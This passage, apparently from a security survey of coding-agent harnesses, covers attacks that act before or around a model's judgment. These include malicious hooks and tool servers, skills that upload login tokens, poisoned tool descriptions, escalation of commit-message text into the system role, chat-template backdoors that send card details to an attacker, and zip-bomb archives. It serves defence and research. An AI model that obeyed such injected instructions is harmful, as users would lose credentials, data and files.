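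Attackers already exploit the period after a user accepts a project folder as trusted. Datadog cites a campaign in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust malicious projects, and VS Code then ran a task defined by the project. It also cites three malicious software packages that installed session-start hooks for Claude Code. Tenable describes a worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, that searches a developer's home directory for coding agents' configuration files and adds a hook to each, so the malware runs whenever the developer starts a session. Asking the user whether to trust a project folder does not protect against a hook in the user's own settings.

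### Tool servers that started without a question

In October 2026, advisories for two more agents described flaws involving tool servers defined by the project. Versions of JetBrains' Junie CLI before 26.8.3 could run code through an untrusted project's tool-server configuration. JetBrains published few details, but updating fixes the flaw. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Coding-Agenten* that the other agent, Z.ai's ZCode, connected to every server listed in a project as soon as the user opened the project. If the server was local, ZCode started the listed program directly.

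Cornelißen observes that neither flaw bypassed an approval, because no approval step existed. In the terms used here, the order condition failed because an effect began without any decision. The person who found the ZCode flaw also put misleading text in a tool's description, which led the agent to send a file of ZCode login details to the outside server. It is unclear from the advisory whether newer versions of ZCode fix the problem. A repair would have to require approval for each server before starting or connecting to it.

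In interactive sessions, Claude Code asks before it uses a project's tool servers. In non-interactive runs, and in programs built with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for writing custom agents, it cannot ask and loads the servers anyway. An automated build system that runs Claude Code on a stranger's contribution may therefore start the stranger's server. Administrators can block individual servers by name. A fail-closed design would load none of the project's servers unless an administrator had approved them beforehand.

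The Python version of that toolkit had a related flaw. When an application resumed an earlier session, the toolkit passed the session's identifier to Claude Code without checking it. If the application accepted identifiers from outsiders, for example through a web form, an outsider could submit text that Claude Code read as a startup option and make it launch a tool server the outsider had chosen. The authority condition failed because the application used its own permissions to act for an outsider. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 0.2.121, released in July. Applications that generated and stored their own identifiers were never exposed.

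### Does trusting a folder mean accepting its code?

The security firm Adversa AI found that accepting Claude Code's trust dialog with a single keypress could let a cloned project run code outside the sandbox. According to Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, no keypress was needed in automated build systems. The blog fixvibecode says Anthropic declined the report. Anthropic's reported position was that a user who trusts a folder consents to the project's whole configuration, so the dialog is working as designed whatever runs afterwards.

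That position fits Anthropic's conduct, since the company has repeatedly patched code that ran before the user accepted. It also makes practical sense. A developer who opens a project to fix its tests will soon run those tests, which are also the project's code. If the project is hostile, blocking its tool server at startup may delay the harm by only a few minutes.

Datadog's researchers object that users cannot make the judgment the dialog requires. A project can run code through hooks, tool servers, editor tasks, environment variables, ordinary programs and commands inside skills. A reviewer has to check all of these because an attacker needs only one. The researchers offer a search for common hiding places, but warn that a project can pass it and still be dangerous. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* points out that the files can also change after the user has trusted them.

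The objection is the stronger argument about safety, even if the vendors' position is a fair way to assign responsibility. A trust dialog that appears at the right moment and covers every path can still fail, because the user cannot tell a safe project from an unsafe one, and giving consent does not help them do so.

A more informative dialog would help somewhat, though a user who sees a program's name still doesn't know what it will do. According to fixvibecode, Gemini CLI shows the user what is about to run and lets them allow or refuse each tool server. Adversa found that Claude Code's dialog was the least informative of those it compared.

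Datadog therefore recommends treating the decision to trust a project like the decision to run its setup script. Developers who would not run a stranger's script on their own machine should open the project in a disposable environment that holds no passwords or access keys. The hostile program may still start before the first prompt, but it will have much less to steal.

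## What do prompt templates and tool loading do before the model can judge?

After the user trusts a project and types a request, the harness still has to build the prompt. While doing so, it may run commands in addition to any processes it started at launch, and it may give a stranger's text as much authority as its own instructions.

### How the harness assembles a prompt

Harnesses differ in the details, but most of them do five things:

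1. **Collect the sources.** The harness gathers its vendor's standing instructions, the project's instruction files, descriptions of tools and skills, and facts about the computer, such as file names or recent changes recorded in Git.
2. **Assign roles.** It labels each piece of text with a role that indicates its authority. OpenAI uses five roles, which are, from highest to lowest, system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Providers train their models to favour the higher role when instructions conflict.
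3. **Mark the boundaries.** It puts tags around some pieces, for example to show where a skill's description begins and ends.
4. **Fill the placeholders.** When the user or the model invokes a skill, the harness inserts any arguments, runs the commands embedded in the skill's text and pastes in their output.
5. **Apply the chat template.** The software that runs the model converts the labelled messages into one long sequence, in the format the model learned during training.

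The model receives the prompt only after the harness has assembled it, so a refusal comes too late to stop any command the harness ran during assembly, as with the release-notes skill described earlier. But hostile text pasted into the prompt changes nothing outside the model's context, and the model may still ignore it.

### Commands inside skills

A skill's text can include commands, which Anthropic calls "dynamic context". In one example from Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, a skill summarises a pull request (a proposed change to a project). Claude Code runs the commands to fetch the changes and reviewers' comments, pastes the results into the skill's text, and only then sends the text to the model. This saves time because the model doesn't have to find and run the commands itself. Anthropic describes the feature as "preprocessing, not something Claude executes".

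Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) tested how this affects a model's ability to refuse. The researchers started with a real malicious skill, Clawsights, which its publisher advertised as a leaderboard for Claude Code users. Its instructions were to retrieve the user's GitHub login token, which can open private code depending on its permissions, and upload it with a usage report. The researchers ran the skill with Claude Opus 4.6, changing only the upload address so that the data would go to their own server. The model identified the theft and refused.

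Clawsights contained no template commands, so the researchers added some that fetched and uploaded the token while Claude Code was preparing the skill's text. The model refused again, but the commands had already uploaded the token. The refusal was misleading because a user who reads "I'm not going to execute this skill" will assume nothing has happened. In later tests with Opus 4.7, Claude Code ran the modified skill without identifying the theft.

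By default, both the user and the model can invoke a skill. When the model invokes one, the template commands run even though the model has read only the skill's name and the description its author wrote. A permission rule can apply to the model's request to use the skill, but it matches the skill's name and arguments, not the commands inside.

Besides the skills in a project's main folder, Claude Code loads skills from a subfolder the first time the model reads or edits a file there, and from any extra folders the user adds to a session. Datadog's researchers warn that someone who reviews skills by hand and checks only the main folder will miss these.

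### What the off-switches cover

Claude Code has a setting, `disableSkillShellExecution`, that replaces each template command with a notice that policy has disabled it. The setting applies to skills from the user's folder, the project, plugins and added folders, but not to skills that come with Claude Code or that an organisation's administrators distribute. Administrators can lock the setting so users cannot reverse it.

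Other controls determine whether a skill is available at all. A deny rule can stop the model from invoking all skills or particular ones. A separate setting can hide a skill from the model, or from both the model and the user, but it does not affect plugin skills. These controls act early enough to prevent harm, but they apply to the whole skill. A user who wants a skill's instructions without its commands needs the first setting instead.

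A skill can also loosen permissions. Its author can list tools that the model may use without asking during the turn that invokes the skill. For a project's skills, the list takes effect once the user has trusted the folder. Datadog's altered skill used such a list to approve every shell command in advance. A permission check gives little protection if the same person wrote the command and its approval. Users who rely on a deny rule against particular shell commands should test whether it blocks them in templates as well as in tool calls.

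The operating system runs a command the same way whether it comes from a template or a tool call, starting a process with the user's permissions. The coverage condition requires a check on every path to an effect, so **commands in templates must pass the same gate as tool calls**. The harness should apply its permission rules, hooks, approval prompts and sandbox to each template command, and ignore any permissions that the skill grants itself. The gate will have weaknesses, since a checker can interpret a command differently from the shell that runs it, but without the gate, template commands would run unchecked.

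The drawback is more interruptions for the user. A harness could reduce them by saving the user's approval of an exact command. It could also leave the command in the skill as plain text and let the model request it through an ordinary tool call. That would be slower, but the model would read the skill before anything ran.

Claude Code looks for placeholders only once, in the original file, so a command's output cannot introduce further commands. The output still enters the prompt, however. If a stranger has commented on the pull request in Anthropic's example, the model reads that comment too.

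### Tool descriptions that redirect the model

A model needs a description of a tool before it can choose to use it. So when a harness connects to an MCP server, it requests a list of tools, and the server returns their names and plain-language descriptions. Embrace The Red's *MCP* describes how Anthropic's Claude desktop app does this every time it starts and inserts the definitions into the system prompt. At that point the model has not made any tool calls, so a permission check on those calls has nothing to examine.

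*Jumping the line* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, demonstrated how a hostile server can use this moment. In a tool description, the researchers falsely stated that the user's operating system required a certain prefix on every shell command. The prefix opened the user's home folder to other people. The applications and models they tested, including Claude Desktop, added the prefix when they used other tools, so the hostile server's own tool never had to run. Trail of Bits calls this "line jumping", and other researchers call it tool poisoning.

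MCP is supposed to ensure that a tool can do harm only when the model calls it and that servers cannot interfere with each other. Trail of Bits argues that the attack breaks both protections. A hostile server can interfere with a trusted one without connecting to it if the hostile server's description changes how the model uses the trusted server's tools.

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often such descriptions succeed. They took 353 real tools from 45 working MCP servers and built 1,348 test cases, each pairing a harmless request with a poisoned tool. In one type of case, the user asks the agent to email a colleague, and the description of an unrelated tool contains an instruction to send all email to a different address. An attack counted as successful if the model requested the harmful action through a legitimate tool.

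Across 20 model configurations, attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and the highest rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. No model explicitly refused in more than 3% of cases. More capable models were often more vulnerable, which the researchers attribute to those models being better at following instructions. The models are now old, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones. The researchers recorded the calls each model requested, before any permission check, so the rates measure how often attacks influenced the model, not how often they caused harm.

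In a real session, the harness would still check the call, and a user who has to approve the email might notice the wrong address. Trail of Bits doubts this defence is dependable, because many users let their agents run commands without approval, and people often use an assistant for work they cannot judge themselves. The approval prompt also doesn't show which text led the model to request the action.

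A check on the tool description can act sooner. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) describes a wrapper that sits between the harness and the server. It records each description on first use so that later changes can be detected, and it can pass descriptions to a guardrail that looks for prompt injection. The wrapper receives the text before the model does, so it is in the right place to intervene. But comparing a description with its first recorded version doesn't help if that version was already malicious, so the guardrail has to catch those cases.

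Guardrails face a harder task with skills. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that a skill file consists entirely of instructions, so a filter cannot treat the presence of instructions as a warning sign. A second model that filters skills has to distinguish bad instructions from good ones. They also cite a scan of 42,447 skills that found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1% of them, though a vulnerability need not be deliberate.

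### Low-trust text in a high-trust position

Roles are supposed to limit the influence of untrusted text. The harness labels a web page's content as tool output, and the model should give any instruction in it less weight than the user's request. This works only if the harness assigns the right label.

Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, examined the labels in 12 harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. They use the term context privilege escalation for two kinds of movement. Text can move from a lower role to a higher one, or from a short-lived place to a lasting one, such as from a single session to a file that the harness loads in every project. If a source j has role ρⱼ and scope σⱼ, and an attacker's text travels from source j to source k, then an escalation occurs when ρⱼ < ρₖ or σⱼ < σₖ. (Here σ stands for scope, not for a trace.)

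One tool reads a harness's source code and lists every source of text that could enter the prompt. To confirm each source, it places a random string there, starts the harness and intercepts the request to the model to see where the string appears. It confirmed 282 sources, of which 183 (64.9%) entered the prompt in the system role, which ranks highest. Another 60 entered as user messages, 30 as tool output and 9 as assistant messages. When compared with a manual inventory of Codex, the tool found 28 of the 30 sources and reported no false ones.

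Some text in the system role came from people the user had no reason to trust. In the version of Claude Code studied, the harness ran Git at launch and put the five most recent commit messages (programmers' notes on their changes) in the system role. If a maintainer uses the agent to review a stranger's pull request, an instruction in a commit message reaches the model with the highest authority before the review begins, even if the code is harmless. The maintainer's earlier decision to trust the project does not help, because it was not about this contributor.

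In other cases, the agent itself has to move the text. A web page might contain an instruction to save a "note" in the project's instruction file, which the harness will load next time in a higher role. The researchers identified 1,761 possible routes of this sort and tested each in two rounds:

1. They ran the agent with an instruction in the low-trust source and checked whether it copied the text into the higher-trust one.
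2. They deleted the original instruction, restarted the agent with an unrelated task and checked whether the copied text loaded and whether the model obeyed it.

With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the text loaded on 1,315 routes and the model followed it on 1,034. In Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, the text loaded on 36 of 51 routes and the model followed it on 31. This gap shows that a model can disregard text even in a privileged position. However, the test instructions were harmless, such as adding a greeting to the answer, so the models had little reason to refuse. The figures are therefore stronger evidence that the text can reach a privileged position than that a model would follow a damaging instruction placed there.

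The harness can intervene in the copying routes, because writing to an instruction file is a tool call. Requiring the user's approval for changes to such files would interrupt many of these routes. The harness has no such chance with the commit messages, because it moved the text itself, so the vendor has to change the role label on that text. Vendors already label similar text differently. Codex and Claude Code load a project's instruction file as a user message, so a harness can evidently work with the lower-authority role. Cline and OpenCode, two other coding agents, load theirs in the system role.

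OpenAI, Google and Cline's developers have released new versions to reduce the problem. Li, Cui and colleagues also want every vendor to publish a context manifest that lists what enters the prompt, when, and in which role. Without one, a defender has to read the source code to learn which text needs checking.

### When the reviewer and the model receive different text

A check on text can also fail because the harness changes the text afterwards, or because the reviewer looks at a different version of it. Skill files use Markdown, a formatting language that many programs display as a finished page with any comments hidden. The model usually receives the raw text, including the comments. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Lie*, hid instructions in such a comment and asked two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air, to format some code. Both proposed reading sensitive data. When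 a warning to treat skills as untrusted was added, both stopped and reported the hidden text. The test was very small, with one task and one result per condition, but the mismatch between the displayed page and the raw text does not depend on the model.

Terminals have a similar weakness, because the control codes that programs use to change colours or move the cursor can also make text invisible. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) found that an early version of Claude Code did not filter these codes out of tool descriptions and results. A user could therefore read a whole description on screen and miss an instruction that the model received. Trail of Bits' wrapper can remove the codes.

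Tags can mislead the model instead of the reviewer. Almost all of the harnesses that Li, Cui and colleagues studied mark boundaries with tags made of ordinary text. If a skill's description includes an imitation of the closing tag, the model may mistake the rest of the description for text from the harness. A filter that reads only the description cannot detect how it will appear in the assembled prompt. The harness can prevent this by altering anything in the description that resembles a tag.

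Any conversion that follows a safety check can give the model text that the check didn't examine. If a service checks an image and then shrinks it for the model, a pattern that looked like noise at full size may turn into readable words. A filter can also miss a forbidden word written in look-alike characters, which another component then replaces with standard letters before the model reads it.

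### Tampered chat templates

The chat template makes the last conversion. It is a small program, usually written in Jinja, that runs every time the software calls the model. People who run models on their own computers often download them as GGUF files, which package the template with the model. Volunteers produce many of these files from the developers' original releases, so a stranger could have altered the template.

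A template can be dangerous as code. In 2024, researchers found that a popular program for loading GGUF files let templates run arbitrary commands on the computer, and its developers fixed this by restricting what a template could do. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, studied a threat that survives the fix, a template that runs no forbidden code but adds text to the prompt. Write m for the conversation, T(m) for the sequence that the original template produces, and h for an attacker's hidden instructions. The altered template T′ works like this:

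- T′(m) = h followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains a chosen phrase
- T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

The hidden instructions appear ahead of the system prompt only when the phrase is present. Otherwise the two templates produce identical output, so testing the model with ordinary questions does not reveal them.

The researchers tried this on 18 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. With hidden instructions to give subtly wrong answers, the models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. The researchers also took over a web-browsing agent. In all four trials in which the agent reached the checkout of a mock shop, it sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes the same basic method.

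Defences against prompt injection did little. On AgentDojo, a standard test of agents, the attack succeeded in 61% of runs with one model, 69% with another and 19% with a third. A defence that marks off untrusted data made no measurable difference. On a second test, one defence reduced the success rate for one model from 83% to 36%, but the agent could no longer complete any legitimate tasks. Such defences examine or mark the messages in m, but the hidden instructions are not in m because the template adds them later. A permission check on the agent's tool calls would still have applied, and might have stopped the card details from being sent out.

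Malicious templates appear to be rare in practice. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* examined templates from about 156,000 GGUF models listed in January 2026 and called the attack "plausible but currently unexploited". *Canary*, an undated and less well documented audit of about 185,000 models, lists 24 dangerous templates. Twenty try to run code in a vulnerable loader, and four alter the model's behaviour. The clearest of the four belongs to a model with "test" in its name, so it may be an experiment.

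Checking a template is possible but easy to get wrong. When Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, its security scans raised no warning because they look for malware and unsafe code. Reading the template on the website may not help either, since an attacker can display a clean template there while the downloaded file contains another, according to Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*. Even the template in the downloaded file may not be the one used. *Inference-Engine Fingerprinting Attacks are Practical* (2026) reports that Ollama, a program for running models locally, sometimes replaces a file's template with the closest match from its own library. This replacement is not a reliable defence, since Fogel and colleagues found that their attack also worked with Ollama.

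The research team recommends comparing the downloaded template with the one that the model's developer published. This catches additions, but also flags templates that many organisations have customised for good reasons. Those organisations could instead compare the file with the version they last approved. Fogel (2026) has also proposed that each template carry a signature and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text. When the research team published, neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, another program for running models, had committed to a fix.

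### Checking the final form

Hidden comments, imitation tags and altered templates all break the binding condition, which requires the harness to use exactly what the check examined. A filter that approves m has not approved T′(m). **The check must therefore examine text in its final form**, after the harness or the model's software has made every substitution and conversion. A human reviewer must also see the raw text the model will receive, or the harness must remove whatever the reviewer cannot see.

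Someone who runs a model locally can apply the template first and filter the result. With a commercial model, the provider usually applies the template on its own servers, so only the provider can check the finished sequence. The harness can still check the messages just before sending them.

Assembling the final prompt can erase evidence of where its text came from. Once a harness has pasted a stranger's commit message into the system prompt, a filter may be unable to distinguish it from the vendor's instructions. The harness has this information when it collects the sources, so it should record each passage's origin and give that record to the filter along with the finished text.

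## Can a check judge an input that must be opened to be read?

A filter can't examine text in its final form until that text exists, and some inputs reach an agent before their contents can be read. The files in an archive are compressed, a server's response is unknown until the agent requests it, and an image can encode text that only a decoding program recovers. The agent has to process such an input to find out whether it is safe, and the processing can do damage.

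Extraction programs, for example, usually write files to disk as they decompress them. A small archive can expand until it fills the disk (a "zip bomb"), or a file inside it can overwrite one the user wanted to keep. The contents reach the model only after the program has finished writing.

In *Step-Zero Attack*, Qin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call this first processing "Step Zero" because it happens before most agent defences act. They proved a limit on which checks can help and measured how often coding agents have problems at this step.

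### Why a preview is not enough

An agent can usually preview an archive by running a program that lists the files and their sizes. But whoever made the archive wrote those sizes, and some extraction programs ignore them and decompress until the data runs out, so a file listed as tiny can turn out to be huge.

Suppose a harmful archive H and a harmless archive S have exactly the same preview, v. A guard sees v and the call a that the agent is about to make, such as a command to extract the archive, and decides whether to block it. Let g(a, v) be the probability that the guard blocks that call. Its overall chance of blocking in each case is a sum over all the calls the agent might make:

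P(block | H) = Σₐ P(a | H) · g(a, v)

P(block | S) = Σₐ P(a | S) · g(a, v)

Qin and colleagues prove that these two probabilities are equal. In plain steps:

1. Before the call, the agent has seen only the archive's location and the preview, which are the same for H and S.
2. The agent is therefore equally likely to make any given call in either case, so P(a | H) = P(a | S).
3. The guard receives only a and v, so g(a, v) is also the same, even if the guard decides partly at random.
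4. Every term in the first sum equals the matching term in the second, so the totals are equal.

A guard that refuses 90% of harmful archives will also refuse 90% of the harmless ones that have the same previews. Making the guard stricter raises both figures.

A guard that reads the model's context can judge an archive's contents only after they enter that context. Any harm done during the call that opens the archive therefore happens before the guard can judge the contents. The harness can prevent such harm only by withholding the call or by limiting what the call can write.

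The proof assumes that the previews match exactly, that the agent and the guard know nothing else that separates the two archives, and that the guard does not open the archive itself. A guard that decompresses the data and counts the bytes escapes the result, because it has information that the preview lacks. The obstacle is a failure of the information condition, and a cleverer guard with the same inputs would do no better. (Computing power can be a separate obstacle. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under cryptographic assumptions, a filter much weaker than the model cannot distinguish some harmful prompts from innocent ones.)

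### A harmful archive and its twin

For their experiment, Qin and colleagues built an archive whose listing shows a total of 3,896 bytes. One of its files has a listed size of 64 bytes but expands to 8 MiB, or 8,388,608 bytes. An extraction program that follows the data instead of the listing writes:

3,896 − 64 + 8,388,608 = 8,392,440 bytes

That is more than 2,000 times the listed total. The harmless twin lists the same file names and sizes in the same order, but the file listed as 64 bytes really is 64 bytes long. The prompt and the preview are the same for both archives, so if agents write too much with the first archive and never with the twin, the cause must be the archive's data.

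The researchers ran each archive once with every combination of seven harnesses (including Claude Code and Codex) and six models (including GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon), for 42 runs per archive. The prompt contained only the file's path, so each agent chose what to do, and the harnesses approved all tool calls automatically. A proxy recorded everything the model received, while a sampler measured the extracted files on disk every 20 milliseconds. Together, these records showed whether a run exceeded a 4 MiB budget before or after the model saw any file's contents.

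The agents did not know about the budget, and 8 MiB is a small amount of data for a modern computer, so going over budget shows only that an agent opened an input of unknown size without setting a limit. But the attacker chooses the size. In seven further runs with a file that expanded to 512 MiB, every agent went over budget, the median run wrote 512 MiB, and the harnesses' default time limits never stopped a command.

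### Most agents extracted first

Agents went over budget in 32 of the 42 runs with the harmful archive, and in 26 of those they did so before the model had seen the contents of any file. No run with the twin went over budget, although agents extracted the twin in 37 runs and the harmful archive in 33. Agents went over budget a median of 2.9 seconds after their first operation on the archive, while the contents of a file took a median of 6.0 seconds to reach the model.

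Seventeen of the breaches came after the agent had looked at a listing. Four of the models also went over budget in all 28 runs with an archive that listed its true size of 8 MiB, and in 12 of those runs they had read that size first. Extracting 8 MiB is reasonable if nobody has mentioned a limit, so this is weak evidence of carelessness. But it does show that an attacker needs to fake the size only to get past defences that trust the listing.

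All 33 agents that extracted the harmful archive used unzip, a standard program. When the researchers ran unzip from a script, without any model, it went over budget every time. Python's built-in library for these archives stopped at the listed size and stayed within budget. The agent influenced the outcome only by choosing the program, which it did before seeing what was inside the archive.

Whether the models went over budget depended heavily on the task. When asked only for one configuration value, the same four models went over budget in 2 of 28 runs and found the value in all 28, because an agent can read a single file without extracting the rest. When asked to extract the project and run its tests, they went over budget every time.

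The ten runs that stayed within budget all used Gemini 4 Argon or GPT-6 Sol. In nine, the agent never extracted the archive, and in the tenth it left out the oversized file. Across three rounds, Gemini 4 Argon inspected the archive without writing anything in 20 of 21 runs, while the four less careful models went over budget in all 84 of theirs. Qin and colleagues recommend training models to inspect an input before processing it, and these results suggest that some models can learn to do so. But the habit may not carry over to other kinds of input, since Gemini 4 Argon also saved mismatched content most often in the tests with network responses and images.

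The main result comes from one archive and one run per combination. Two other independently built archives each gave the same outcome in all 28 runs, but those runs used only the four models that had always gone over budget. Calls were also approved automatically, and a person might have stopped some of them. But a person who saw only the command and the listing would be in the same position as the guard in the proof.

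### Harm that comes after reading

The network and image tests produced a different pattern. In one test, a server returned text with a file name that belonged to different text. Reading the response changed nothing on the disk. The harm came when the agent saved the text under the wrong name. In all 131 network and image runs in which an agent wrote the named file, including runs with harmless twins, the model had read the input before the agent wrote the file. A guard that reads the model's context could therefore have acted in time.

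The tool, as well as the input, determines whether the harm comes before or after reading. Some download programs can save a response under the name the server suggests, in the same call that fetches it. The file is then on the disk before the model reads any of it.

Agents saved the mismatched text in 11 of 42 runs when the name and the text arrived together, and in 19 of 42 when an image encoded both. These figures overstate the harm, because agents could not tell from the input what the file should contain. In another version, Qin and colleagues included a hash of the correct content that agents could check against what they received, and wrong saves fell to 1 in 42 for each kind of input.

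Part of that improvement came from two clues: the web address contained the word "digest", another term for a hash, and an agent could guess the correct content from the file name. With a neutral address and random content, agents computed the hash in only 14 of 28 runs and saved the wrong text in 7. When the prompt asked them to fetch and save the attachment, they saved mismatched text in 27 of 28 runs, including 12 in which they pointed out the mismatch.

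A hash also gives no protection if the attacker supplies it, so it has to come from someone other than the sender of the content. When the server sent a correct hash of its own replacement text, agents overwrote an existing protected file in 9 of 28 runs.

### An extractor that counts

Since the harm from the archive occurs during extraction, Qin and colleagues put their repair there. They wrote a replacement extractor with two operations. The first, "peek", decompresses each file, reports how many bytes it produced and writes nothing. The second, "extract", works as follows:

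1. Decompress the files into a private staging folder, a chunk at a time, counting the bytes.
2. Before writing a chunk, check whether it would take the total over the budget. If it would, refuse the archive.
3. If every file fits, move them all into the project.

Suppose the extractor produces chunks of 65,536 bytes and has already staged the archive's small files, which total 3,832 bytes. After 63 chunks of the large file, the total is 4,132,600 bytes. The next chunk would bring it to 4,198,136, which is over the 4,194,304-byte budget, so the extractor refuses, leaving the project folder unchanged.

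The extractor counts the same bytes that end up in the project, so it doesn't need to rely on a listed size, and nothing can change between the check and the use. It also rejects files whose names lead outside the destination folder, and it replaces a protected file only on request.

In scripted tests on ten harmful archives, with five trials each, the extractor stayed within budget in all 50 trials. It also unpacked every harmless twin completely. A gate that read the archives' declared sizes succeeded in 30 of the 50 trials and in the worst case let 512 MiB through. A program that monitored disk use and stopped unzip near the limit never let more than 4.5 MiB through, but it left a half-extracted project each time. The counting extractor took a median of 58 milliseconds on a harmless twin, while unzip took 6, but the extra time is negligible compared with a model call.

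The idea is older than coding agents. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, warns programmers that an attacker can forge the file sizes listed in an archive and advises measuring the data as it is read. Its sample code limits each file to 100 MiB and allows 1,000 entries but sets no limit on the total, so an archive that passed could still produce nearly 100 GiB. The code also writes each file before reading the next, so a refusal partway through leaves the earlier files in place unless the archive is first extracted to a staging area. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary code should enforce such limits, because asking a language model to judge how far an archive will expand violates complete mediation and makes the protection needlessly complex.

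A security scanner that opens archives needs the same care, because an archive can be crafted to attack the scanner itself. GitLab's *GHSA-9mqm-qcwf-5qhg* (2026) describes a flaw in CredSweeper, a tool that searches files for passwords and keys. CredSweeper fully decompressed some inputs before checking them against its limit, and it compared each file in an archive with the whole limit rather than the amount remaining. A crafted archive could therefore exhaust the computer's memory or processor during the check. Version 1.16.0 fixes this.

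### Offering a safe tool and enforcing it

Qin and colleagues then tested the extractor with working agents, using the seven harnesses and the four models that had always gone over budget.

| Arrangement | Archive | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|
| Counting extractor available beside the ordinary shell | Original | 28 of 28 |
| Counting extractor replaces unzip | Original | 0 of 28 |
| Gate that trusts declared sizes | All size records match the harmless twin's | 28 of 28 |
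| Counting extractor replaces unzip and Python's extraction functions | All size records match the harmless twin's | 1 of 28 |

When the safe tool was optional, agents called it in 5 of 28 runs and used an ordinary extraction program in all 28. Replacing unzip removed that choice without noticeably reducing the agents' usefulness. On a task that required extracting the project and running its tests, agents finished in 25 of 28 runs with the replacement and 23 without it. With so few runs, the true effect on the completion rate could be anywhere from a loss of 14 percentage points to a gain of 29.

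The zero in the table was partly luck. After the extractor rejected the archive, 15 of the 28 agents tried to extract it another way, almost always with Python's library. They stayed within budget only because that library stops at the listed size, which this archive understated. The library would have extracted a huge file in full if the archive had listed its size correctly, so the researchers also replaced Python's extraction functions for the later test.

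The one breach in that test occurred because a harness called the original unzip program by its full path, while the replacement took effect only when an agent called unzip by name. Qin and colleagues conclude that the gate belongs in the harness's tool layer, or that the operating system should enforce a limit beneath the agent. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a Linux sandbox that could help, since it captures file writes from any program the agent picks, then merges them, discards them or keeps them for inspection. The captured files still take up space, so the sandbox would also need a size limit.

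OpenClaw, an agent harness, had a similar gap. Its extractor set no strict limits on archives during installations and updates until February 2026, when a fix capped the number of entries and the bytes extracted, according to OSV's *GHSA-h89v-j3x9-8wqj* (2026). Two weeks later, OSV's *GHSA-77hf-7fqf-f227* (2026) reported that the skill installer used separate code for one archive format, which the new size limit did not cover. OpenClaw's developers fixed that in version 2026.3.2.

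The prototype by Qin and colleagues would have two weaknesses even if it covered every extraction program. Its budget applies to each call separately, so an agent could extract two 3 MiB archives in turn and write 6 MiB in total. A harness would have to keep a running total to prevent that. The prototype also reads its budget from an environment variable, which the agent could change, so a real deployment should store the budget where the agent cannot change it.

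For network responses, Qin and colleagues tested only a warning, which they consider a hint because the agent can ignore it. Their tool compared the content with the hash and reported a mismatch, but the agent could still save the file. Agents rejected the content in 25 of 28 runs, about as often as when they could compute the hash themselves. In the one run that ended with a wrong save, the agent read the warning, repeated the calculation, called the content a swapped payload and then saved it under the original name as a reference copy. In an enforced version, the harness's write tool would refuse any content that did not match, but the researchers have not yet tested this with working agents.

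### From archives to commands

A shell command can be as opaque as an archive, because a command to build a project may run a script whose contents don't appear in the command. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 pairs of tasks to test this. Both tasks in a pair have the same request and command, but in one the project's tool also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone.

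Approvers that judged only text tended to block both tasks in a pair or neither, roughly as the proof predicts. One guardrail model, TS-Guard, blocked the harmful command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and the matching command in 8.8% of the safe ones. A stronger model that read the whole conversation blocked more of the dangerous commands, but also 61.8% of the safe ones.

Wu and colleagues' proposed system, Caper, applies the staging idea to whole commands. It takes a snapshot of the agent's container, an isolated environment with its own files, and runs the command there with the network off. A separate model then reads a short report of what the command did. If that model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked only 1.0% of the safe ones. Harm occurred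 in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 71.6% when the same agent ran without any approval.

The study also compared Caper with YoloFS, which shows the agent a summary of the changes after each command and relies on the agent to undo any damage. As with the safe extractor, giving the agent a way to avoid harm was not enough. In Claude Code, 35.3% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm with YoloFS, compared with 6.9% with Caper.

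Caper can hold back only effects that stay inside the container, so it switches the network off. Its report also describes only one run. A program could detect the sandbox and do nothing suspicious there, or delay its damage until a later command. The benchmarks included no attacker who tried either.

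## What can change between a check and the action it allowed?

Caper keeps exactly the changes that its second model has reviewed. Many checks offer no such guarantee. An agent reads a file, a price or a web page, decides that an action is safe, and acts a few seconds later, when someone may have changed what it read. This is a TOCTOU error, and it breaks the binding condition. (An approval that outlives the files it covered is a slower version of the same problem.)

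### A race over a file name

Researchers studying operating systems described this kind of flaw in the 1970s. Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, analysed a common form of it on Unix, where some programs run with an administrator's rights even when an ordinary user starts them. Suppose such a program has to save a log in a file that the user names. Because the program could write anywhere, it first checks whether the user may write to that file, and then opens the file. Between the two steps, the user replaces the file with a link to the system's password file. The same name now leads to the password file, so the program opens that with an administrator's rights. Several versions of xterm, a terminal program, had this flaw.

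The error is possible because Unix looks up a file name again each time a program uses it, and the name may by then point to a different file. A program can avoid this by using a file descriptor, a number Unix gives it when it opens a file. The descriptor keeps referring to that file even if the name later points to another one. If the program opens the file once and uses the descriptor to both check and write to it, nobody can substitute a different file. Somebody may still be able to change the file's contents, because the descriptor determines only which file the program is using.

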